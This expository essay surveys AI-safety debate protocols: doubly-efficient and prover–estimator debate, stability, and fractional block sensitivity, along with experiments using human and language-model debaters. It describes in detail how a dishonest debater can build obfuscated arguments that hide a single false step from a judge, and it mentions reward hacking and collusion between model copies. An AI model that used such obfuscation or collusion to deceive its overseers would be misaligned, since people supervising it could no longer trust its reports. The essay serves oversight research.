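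This restating makes the debate very long. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker estimates that even with the best modern PCPs, this approach increases the length to at least the cube of the original size. His own version is nearly as short as the circuit that would judge the ordinary debate.

Drucker gets this saving from Braverman and Rao's method for encoding a conversation so that both people still reach the right result if an adversary corrupts almost a quarter of the symbols. In a debate encoded this way, Player 0 can respond to a false claim so that the transcript differs in a constant share of places from every transcript that would support the claim. This property, which Drucker calls stability, lets random checks detect a false claim, just as ε-robustness did for one model's evaluation tree. Player 1 finishes with a PCP of proximity, which lets a verifier check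 that a text is close to an acceptable one.

The players also have to prove in a short extra debate that they used the code correctly. They need this debate because nobody has an explicit construction for one part of the code, although theorists have proved that suitable constructions exist. A player can propose one and defend it against the other player's objections.

Both versions end with a PCP about the judge's rule, so the rule must be fully written down. Russell and Sundaram show that with a random oracle, for any fixed *k*, some problems in NP have no debate that a verifier can check by reading on the order of *nᵏ* bits, even if it can flip any polynomial number of coins. As in Fortnow's example with a single prover, the hard claim is about an oracle question too long for the verifier to read. A second player can't help if the verifier can't read the question the player points to.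 Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because the judge reads the whole disputed question.

The opponent also has to choose deliberately. In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues studied a Player 0 who only makes random legal moves. These debates can still decide everything in PSPACE when there is no oracle, but Russell and Sundaram show that with a random oracle they can decide less than debates with a strategic opponent. In the contract example, an opponent who named a clause at random would find the bad one only once in a thousand debates.

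Random checks and a strategic opponent can also work together. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, consider a judge who hears the whole debate in order but can remember only a fixed amount. The players debate a computation that tracks several positions in the input at once, for example four. The prover reports what is at each position, and the judge secretly picks one at random to follow. A prover who has to lie about one of the four positions escapes detection with probability at most 3/4, so 11 repetitions catch the lie with probability above 95%. Spot-checking works here because there are only four positions to check at any moment, however long the debate lasts.

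In the earlier protocol, if the judge missed a lie, the debate might never end. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, solves this by letting the opponent concede a round after such a lie. The judge then starts again and randomly picks a finger to follow.

### Why a constant number of queries does not contradict the lower bound

A constant number of queries seems to conflict with another theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time*. If the answer to a problem depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, even a judge who may toss coins and err up to a third of the time needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 queries, which is at least 17 for a question of a million bits.

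The lower bound counts every bit the judge reads, including bits of the question. Condon and colleagues count only the bits their verifier reads from the debate, not those it reads from the question.

The proof of the lower bound depends on this difference. Suppose the problem is whether a string of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones. Two strings that differ only in bit *i* then have opposite answers. If one debater argues honestly about the first string and the other about the second, the resulting transcript could have come from a debate about either string, so the judge must read bit *i* of the string itself to tell the two strings apart.

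Across all possible answers, a judge who makes fewer than log₂ *n* − 3 queries can reach fewer than *n*/8 positions. For at least seven-eighths of the positions, the judge gives the same verdict on both strings and is wrong about one of them. The error rate is therefore at least 7/16, which is more than a third. Coin tosses don't help, because a randomised judge is a random mixture of judges who each have at least this error rate. A verifier who can read the question without using any queries can look directly at bit *i*.

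The papers also differ in whether they count the address of a check. Bob's pointer counts towards the total of log₂(*s*) + 3 because the judge has to read it. In the debate system of Condon and colleagues, the verifier chooses the address by tossing coins, and coin tosses don't count as queries.

An auditor's choice of definition depends on who reads the question. If the question is a long contract and the judge is a lawyer, reading it is the main expense. A program can read the contract almost for free, but it can't decide whether the clauses are fair.

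### What the opponent must be able and willing to do

All these guarantees assume that the honest debater plays well. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with Robert Moses, who gained enormous power over New York without holding elected office. He drafted state laws with a few key phrases that gave him authority, and the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. The essay suggests making a debate about such a law safe by using an opponent with equal legal skill, an "anti-Robert Moses". A weaker opponent might miss the significance of those phrases.

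Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater in the doubly-efficient protocol, because the theorem assumes that the honest debater, B, can run the whole evaluation and knows how the judge would answer every question. If B finds only 90% of bad clauses, a prover who can predict which ones B will miss can get a bad contract accepted every time.

An honest A also needs to predict the judge almost perfectly. If A predicts 99% of the answers in a tree of 10,000 leaves correctly, B can win by pointing to any one of the 100 or so mistakes, even if the conclusion would still hold with 500. A random check could allow for a few mismatches, but this protocol treats a harmless mistake like a decisive lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that they may overestimate the debaters' ability, and leave open whether the protocol can work with debaters who know the judge's answers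 only approximately.

The debaters must also have opposing incentives, as they do in the formal game. Two copies of one model might learn to cooperate, or B might have some other reason to let a false claim pass. If the system accepts A's answer whenever B is silent, it can't distinguish an opponent who found nothing from one who chose not to speak.

Finally, B must be able to find the error. Running the evaluation guarantees this only if A can write the evaluation out in steps that people could judge, and the full list of steps may be far too long even for an AI system to write. In that case the debaters have to argue about larger steps, and B may know that A's argument is false without knowing which step is wrong.

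## What happens when nobody can locate the false step?

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI models. They found that an honest debater could know that the other side's argument was false and still be unable to find the mistake in it. Such an argument, called obfuscated, defeats both an auditor who checks random steps and an opponent whose job is to point to the false one.

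### The experiments with human debaters

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first experiments, which used short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two debaters who understood the physics argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because honesty is supposed to have a systematic advantage in debate, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show that.

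Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team introduced a strict format. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and object to the other's claims. The next round covers only one disputed objection. The judge decides the debate based on the last round, which should concern something narrow. Cross-examination kept debaters from changing what their earlier words meant.

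Under the rules, the judge had to assume an argument was correct if a debater couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere in it.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had fixed several other problems but not this one. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. At the early branches of these arguments, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than examining every node. Their evidence was a handful of worked examples, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

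### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for defending an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these claims the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false things to make the false answer follow.

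In formal logic, the method is mechanical. To defend a claim P, the debater picks some other statement Q and makes two claims: that Q implies P, and that "Q implies P" itself implies P. Together they prove P. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives these results:

| | Q ⇒ P | (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
|---|---|---|
| P is true | true | true |
| P is false and Q is true | false | true |
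| P is false and Q is false | true | false |

If P is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and anyone who doesn't know whether Q is true doesn't know which one. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, with a new statement in place of Q each time, to get four claims, then eight. After 14 rounds there are 16,384 claims, and exactly one is false. If every new statement is as likely to be true as false, the false claim is equally likely to be any of them. If P is true, all 16,384 claims are true.

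The rounds of Dinur's gap amplification raise the share of violated constraints, whereas each round of this recipe halves the share of false claims. A prover who writes a PCP can't dilute an error this way, because the format makes a false claim fail a large share of the checks even if nobody knows where the original mistake was. In an ordinary argument, the one flaw can stay in a single step, so somebody has to know where it is.

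### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

A person can know that a number has factors without knowing any of them. By a theorem of Fermat, if *p* is an odd prime, then 2*ᵖ*⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

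The honest debater reports that a primality test finds RSA-2048 to be composite, and proves the test correct in two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater also uses two steps to argue that RSA-2048 is prime, picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

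Those last two claims can't both be true, but the honest debater can't tell which one is false. Anybody who could always tell would be able to find a factor within about 2,000 rounds by repeatedly halving the range. RSA encryption relies on such factoring being infeasible.

The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the honest proof must have a wrong step, though it is hard to say which. If the judge follows either argument down to a small claim, one debater says it is correct and the other says it is very probably correct but might not be.

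Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a 617-digit number is to factor, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find the number's factors. They found no such clear difference to point to in the physics debates. A physicist may feel from experience that an approach is needlessly messy, but that feeling is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't solved many physics problems.

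### Which arguments a random check can support

An auditor who checks 100 random claims from the honest version of the 16,384-claim tree finds that all are true. With the dishonest version, the auditor finds the same thing more than 99% of the time.

The debaters' own confidence estimates hardly help a judge find the false step. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of two honest physics arguments and already had about 30 nodes in each. At the leaves, the widest gap between the two sides was about 100% confidence in a claim against 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident of a physics claim to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of a layperson.

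The judge could accept every argument in which nobody has demonstrated a flaw, but this lets obfuscated arguments through and so loses soundness. The judge could instead reject every argument that the opponent says is flawed somewhere, but this loses completeness, because a dishonest opponent can always say so.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only when descending through it at random would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. This works if the argument is small enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong, as with ε-robust evaluations. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

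Barnes and Christiano's conclusion rules out much of what debate was originally meant to achieve. Debaters with unlimited computing power could establish claims whose full arguments were exponentially long. When the debaters' computing power is limited, Barnes and Christiano think debate can reach only the class MA, in which a prover writes out a proof of manageable length and a verifier who may toss coins reads it. They add that if the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through all of it.

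*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that amount of work matters. Suppose an AI model reasons in 1,000 steps, each of which a person could follow only if the model expanded it into 1,000 smaller ones. The full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, the model writes out its own 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the model expands only that one, so it writes 2,000 steps in total. But if neither side knows the answers to the intermediate questions, a dishonest model can fill them in so that exactly one is wrong. The opponent then has to check every branch, so the debate no longer takes less work than going through the full argument.

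Amplification has the same weakness, although it has no dishonest debater. The person may split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer. Suppose the person asks, for each of a million ranges, whether a 617-digit number has a factor in that range. A model that always answers "no" will be right almost every time, and the person who combines the answers will conclude that the number is prime even if it isn't. A sound decomposition with a correct conclusion can look the same, and Barnes and Christiano note that we can't always tell the two apart without unpacking the entire tree.

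### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a response in June 2025. In their protocol, the opponent only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The main theorem in the first version contained an error caused by its definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected. The corrected version appears in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026).

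Alice, the prover, begins by answering a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round after that has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* sub-claims. A fixed rule determines what their answers imply about the claim.
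3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she gains the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the earlier probability minus the result. Bob loses whatever she gains.
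5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgement of the claim replaces the random draw. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round, so the last round counts most.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives "prime" a probability of zero. In this example the number has just one prime factor in those ranges, so he says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination of true and false claims drawn from his probabilities then implies that the number is composite, which agrees with his zero. Bob has to give probabilities for whole combinations because if he gave each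 claim an independent 90% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, which contradicts his zero.

Alice must now pick a range and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. Suppose she says "too low" and a judge could settle the matter directly. Nine times out of ten the range contains no factor and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten it contains the factor and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

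Bob's 90% was wrong about every range, since each claim is either true or false. But his numbers were indistinguishable from the truth, meaning that, on average over the questions, Alice could not tell draws from his probabilities apart from the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with this property exists for any Alice. They start with equal probabilities for all combinations. Whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes Bob's draws from the true answers, they adjust his probabilities to counter it. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains.

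Nobody can run this construction, because each adjustment uses the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists, and training has to find him. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion when a claim has ten sub-claims. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Why true arguments must be stable

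The reverse can also happen, with Alice honest and Bob dishonest. Suppose the number is prime and all ten of her claims are true. Bob can give the same probabilities as before, zero for "prime" and 90% for each range. Alice knows that every range is empty, but whichever she picks, she can show only that Bob is off by 0.1. If she divides that range into ten, Bob can spread his error across the parts so that he is off by only 0.01 on each.

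The stability condition limits how thinly Bob can spread his false answers across the sub-claims. A decomposition is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion needs more than half of them. Bob must change the answers for at least 15 of the 60 favourable studies to overturn the conclusion. If he picks 15 at random, each one changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its steps to be true, and they are, changing one at random is enough. Each step then changes with probability 1/10, so ρ is 10.

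Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels of splitting:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim in her tree, and the tree is ρ-stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward to 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

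If Alice's two conditions hold for almost all questions, training her to maximise her reward against a Bob who responds well should therefore make her answer almost all of them correctly. Her average reward also shows whether the training has worked, because it stays below the known threshold if she is often wrong. With ρ = 2 and five levels, the threshold is 1/64. In a conjunctive tree with ten sub-claims at each split, it is one in a million, no better than choosing branches at random.

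Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still prevent her from gaining from a false answer, but she may not be rewarded for a true one either. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both limitations for the same class of problems.

### Does this solve the problem?

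Barnes praised the technical work in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 summary of the protocol, but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also found the paper's title misleading and expected the next version to change it. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

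Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why the result wasn't a bigger advance, since obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Irving had already agreed with Barnes's original comment.

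The 2026 paper supports Barnes on this point. If every decomposition that Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. It broadly accepts the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano were already willing to trust. The paper adds a precise condition for robustness and a training game in which hiding a flaw earns nothing, even though the opponent can't find it either.

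How much this helps depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But exceptions seem easy to think of. In Christiano's example, a model that learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translations may know what a sentence means without having a compact, stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, though under a definition of stability that they later replaced. They also ask whether a judge could tell whether three given pieces of evidence are independent.

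Irving pointed out that stability would be easy to get if Alice didn't also have to know the answers to her sub-claims. She could rewrite any problem as polynomials over a finite field, much as the PCP theorem does, and there would always be plenty of independent evidence. Such an encoding can spread the flaw, but only through sub-claims about points that correspond to no real question, such as (5, 8) in the lawyer example, and Alice may not know the answers to these.

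Irving also said that Alice and Bob must know roughly the same things, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that she could follow but Bob couldn't.

Barnes also hopes for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can usually tell quickly whether a lemma about a primality test is right, but nobody can do the same for a claim about the factors of RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested such a test in 2024. The opponent makes up a similar problem with a hidden solution, or trapdoor, and challenges the first debater to solve it. For instance, the opponent could multiply two secret primes and ask which range contains one of them. A debater who can't answer has no grounds for certainty about such ranges. The idea works for some classes of problem and fails for others.

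### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover–estimator debate. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and argued about answers to reading-comprehension questions on long passages. Stronger language models judged the final claims. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

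Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, rather than to the size of the models. Their transcripts suggest a simpler obstacle. In the debate they print, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%. Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator to be accurate instead of to beat the prover. Because they used shallow trees and planted no hidden flaws, their results provide little evidence about obfuscation.

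Other experiments on debate have had mixed results. Elasky and Nakasako compared it with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model, and debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more encouraging results. When researchers trained a single model on mathematics problems and used a language model's verdicts as rewards, the rewards kept rising, but the model's true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this effect.

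Accuracy figures like these don't measure how often an honest debater loses because it can't find a flaw. Irving considers most experiments since 2020 too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer studies in which well-trained human judges engage deeply with each debate and must reach the right answer almost every time. Pfau suggests measuring how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau isn't sure what would count as independent evidence for that.

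## How much may a conclusion depend on any one sub-claim?

In prover–estimator debate, the number ρ measures how easily a few wrong answers can overturn an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that the opponent, Bob, can use the same calculation to decide which sub-claims to check and how often. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. He doesn't have to estimate probabilities or know which sub-claim is false.

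In the paper's main example, an AI agent called Alice has carried out a research project in quantitative social science. One of her claims is that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Suppose everyone would accept this claim if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported the assumption. The claim then splits into one sub-claim for each paper, that the paper is correct and supports the assumption.

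Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a false sub-claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. He ignores the other 33 papers, because mistakes about those could only have lowered her count.

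If Alice says that just 50 papers support the assumption, a single false sub-claim is enough to remove the majority. One random check has only a 1/50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain.

In general, if Alice says that *s* sub-claims are true and the conclusion requires at least *m* of them to be true, then a false conclusion means that at least *s* − *m* + 1 of the *s* are false. In this case ρ is *s*/(*s* − *m* + 1), and checking one sub-claim at random finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

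| True according to Alice (out of 99) | Needed for the conclusion | Fewest false if the conclusion is false | Chance that one check finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 50 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 50 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 99 |

When there are many papers and two-thirds of them support the claim, ρ is 4, because a lie must involve at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of the two-thirds. The last row is a conjunctive argument, for which ρ always equals the number of sub-claims.

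ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the aggregator. Suppose she says that a contract with 1,000 clauses is bad because of clause 417 and that the other 999 clauses are fine. If she is wrong about the contract, she must be wrong about clause 417, so ρ is 1 and one question settles the matter. If she says that all 1,000 clauses are fine, ρ is 1,000.

### The linear program

The general definition has to allow for aggregators that give some sub-claims more importance than others. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims reverses the conclusion. When her conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them gives the true conclusion.

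A liar wants to spread the false answers so that no sub-claim is a good place to look. To describe such a plan, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. For every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*)

If a liar picks block *B* with probability *w*(*B*)/ρ, each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so a single check catches the liar with probability at most 1/ρ.

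Finding ρ is a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Every such program has a dual with the same optimal value, and here the dual describes Bob's best plan. He gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ *tᵢ*

Bob then checks sub-claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. The weights in any false block add up to at least 1, so he checks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

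For example, suppose a regulator approves a drug only if its factory has passed an inspection and more than half of 90 studies find that the drug works. Alice says that the factory passed and that 60 studies are favourable. If the drug should not be approved, she must be wrong about the factory or about at least 15 of the 60 studies. Bob gives the factory a weight of 1 and each of the 60 studies a weight of 1/15, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5. He therefore checks the factory one time in five and each study one time in 75, and catches either kind of lie with probability at least 1/5. If he chose uniformly among all 91 sub-claims, he would find a lie about the factory only one time in 91.

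The ε-robust evaluations of Chen and colleagues are the case in which every answer gets the same weight. If there are ℓ answers, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ of them, so giving each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) satisfies Bob's constraints. The weights add up to 1/ε, so ρ is at most 20 when ε = 5%.

A conclusion can have a small ρ without being robust. The drug approval has ρ = 5, but one false answer about the factory can overturn it, so it is ε-robust only for ε below 1/91. An auditor who relied on robustness alone would have to check everything.

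### Debating how sensitive the argument is

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a limit for ρ and a number of levels *d*. Alice answers the original question, which becomes the current claim. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each of them. She loses if the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the current claim.
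2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. She loses if it is above the limit.
3. If she is still in the debate, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the probabilities from the linear program. It becomes the current claim.

After *d* levels, the judge answers the current claim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, at least one of her sub-answers must be wrong too, and Bob moves to a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same is true at each level below, so after *d* levels the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. If her original answer is right, and she can find a tree within the limit and answer every sub-claim in it correctly, she always wins, whatever Bob does.

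This guarantee covers every individual question, unlike the one for prover–estimator debate. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Bob follows the same instructions against any Alice, so nobody has to train him against each new version of her.

The protocol also deals with obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime because ten ranges contain no factor. Bob can't tell which sub-claim is false, but he can see that the argument depends on all ten, so ρ is 10. If the limit on ρ is 4, Alice loses immediately.

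Bob has to be able to solve the linear program. Ten sub-claims give at most 1,023 possible blocks, which a computer can handle easily. Ninety-nine could give around 10²⁹, although a rule as regular as majority voting has a simple formula. The paper assumes that the aggregator is simple, and a complicated rule with many sub-claims could make the linear program impractical to solve.

In a tree with three levels, 99 sub-claims at each split and a limit of 4 for ρ, one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 runs are enough to catch it with probability 95%, and the judge answers at most one question in each run. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

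Alice does more work than the judge. She answers up to 297 sub-claims in each run, or up to about 57,000 in 191 runs, which is only 6% of the number of leaves. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would answer just one question, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 leaves and Bob would have to go through them.

### What each level costs

Each extra level multiplies the number of runs by about ρ. The table gives the number of runs needed to catch a false answer with 95% probability when every claim has 99 sub-claims. A ρ of 2 corresponds to almost unanimous support in a majority vote.

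| Levels | Leaves | Runs if ρ = 2 | Runs if ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 23 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 95 | 3,067 |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 3,067 | 3.1 million |

With ρ = 4, the number of runs grows roughly as the number of leaves to the power 0.3. This is a very large reduction, though smaller than the one the PCP theorem gives.

The fractional version of block sensitivity matters in deep trees. Ordinary block sensitivity counts how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping. In the example with 66 papers, only three blocks of 17 fit, while the fractional version gives 66/17, or about 3.9. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, show that the whole-number version can be misleading when a rule is nested inside itself. One rule with six inputs, due to Paterson, has a block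 sensitivity of 4 whatever the inputs are. In the long run, each level of nesting multiplies this by 4.5, rather than by 4 as researchers had assumed. Over ten levels, the figure would be about three times as large as under that assumption.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that, as a tree gets deeper, its ordinary block sensitivity always ends up growing at the same rate as its fractional block sensitivity. An auditor who wants to know how much checking a deep tree will need should therefore use fractional block sensitivity from the start.

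### Why a checker can't do much better

Theorists had already studied almost the same problem for a single split, as randomised certificates. A verifier has a list of claimed answers and can look up the true ones. It must always accept if the two lists are identical, and reject with probability at least one half if the true answers lead to a different conclusion. The smallest average number of look-ups needed is the randomised certificate complexity. Kulkarni and Tal (2013) explain in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* that this equals fractional block sensitivity up to a constant factor.

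Aaronson, who introduced this measure, proved in *Quantum Certificate Complexity* that a simple verifier is nearly optimal. It looks up each answer independently with a fixed probability and rejects if it finds any disagreement. Choosing each look-up based on earlier results reduces the number of look-ups by at most a constant factor.

With 66 papers out of 99, an auditor who wants certainty would have to confirm 50 of them, compared with 11 random checks for 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues show that if we measure each rule by its hardest list of answers, the number of checks needed for certainty can grow as the square of the fractional block sensitivity, but no faster. Alice's list need not be the hardest one, so the gap in a particular debate can be wider.

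*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound for whole trees. Suppose the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and every leaf contains a different question. Then for any checker that asks at most *m* questions about the leaves, some other set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, talk to Alice and choose each question after hearing the previous answers.

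A checker that is right with probability 95% in both cases must accept one at least 95% of the time and the other at most 5% of the time. These rates differ by at least 90 percentage points, so *m* must be at least 0.9ρ*ᵈ*. For the tree with three levels and ρ = 4, that is 58 questions, about a third of the number the protocol uses. For the contract with 1,000 clauses and a checker that must be right only two-thirds of the time, the formula gives the familiar minimum of 333.

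The proof uses the liar's program. The checker's chances of asking about each leaf add up to at most *m*. For a single split, a liar who picks a sensitive block according to the optimal plan falsifies each answer with probability at most 1/ρ. The checker's chances of asking about the falsified answers therefore add up to at most *m*/ρ on average, so for at least one block they add up to at most *m*/ρ. If the liar falsifies that block, the checker sees what it would have seen otherwise, unless it asks about one of the answers in the block.

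In a tree, the liar first finds a sensitive block of sub-claims whose branches the checker rarely visits. The liar then does the same inside each of those branches, down to the leaves. Each level divides the checker's chance of catching the lie by ρ.

The bound is consistent with the contract debate, in which an opponent writes "417" and the lawyer answers a single question, because *m* includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. In that debate, Bob already knew what the lawyer thought of every clause, and the theorem would count the questions he needed to find out. The bound therefore reflects how hard the flaw is to find, and Bob may do better if he can predict human answers without asking.

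The paper mentions this possibility as an open problem. Another way to avoid the bound would be to stop treating human judgement as a black box, but the PCP theorem would then require someone to read the "code" behind a person's judgement, which the paper considers implausible.

The lower bound also applies to a given tree. If Alice can find a less sensitive argument for the same claim, the debate takes less work, so she has a reason to look for one.

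### Claims that are conjunctive by nature

The paper defends its limit on ρ as a natural restriction when people make fuzzy judgements. If one piece of evidence can overturn a conclusion and every piece relies on an imprecise judgement, we should be suspicious of the argument. For example, suppose people judge each of 99 true sub-claims correctly with probability 99%, and their mistakes are independent. They will get all 99 right only 37% of the time, so they would usually reach the wrong conclusion if it depended on all 99 sub-claims, but almost never if it depended on a majority of them.

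Barnes had already raised the main objection in 2025, in the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes argued that a strong stability requirement rules out every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunctive argument or a proof that needs every step. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness, and that the important question is how quickly exploring the tree reveals the dishonest debater. The new protocol fits this description, since a conjunction of three sub-claims has a ρ of only 3 and takes little work to check.

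Long conjunctions can pass the sensitivity test. Suppose Alice claims that all 1,024 clauses in a contract are fine. She splits the contract into two halves and claims that both are fine, then splits each half in the same way. Every split has ρ = 2, within a limit of 4. But it takes ten levels to reach a single clause, so if only one clause is bad, Bob finds it with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

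The sensitivities of the successive splits still multiply to 1,024 however Alice groups the clauses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that any step-by-step computation can be split in half like this. An auditor should therefore limit ρ*ᵈ* for the whole tree as well as ρ for each split.

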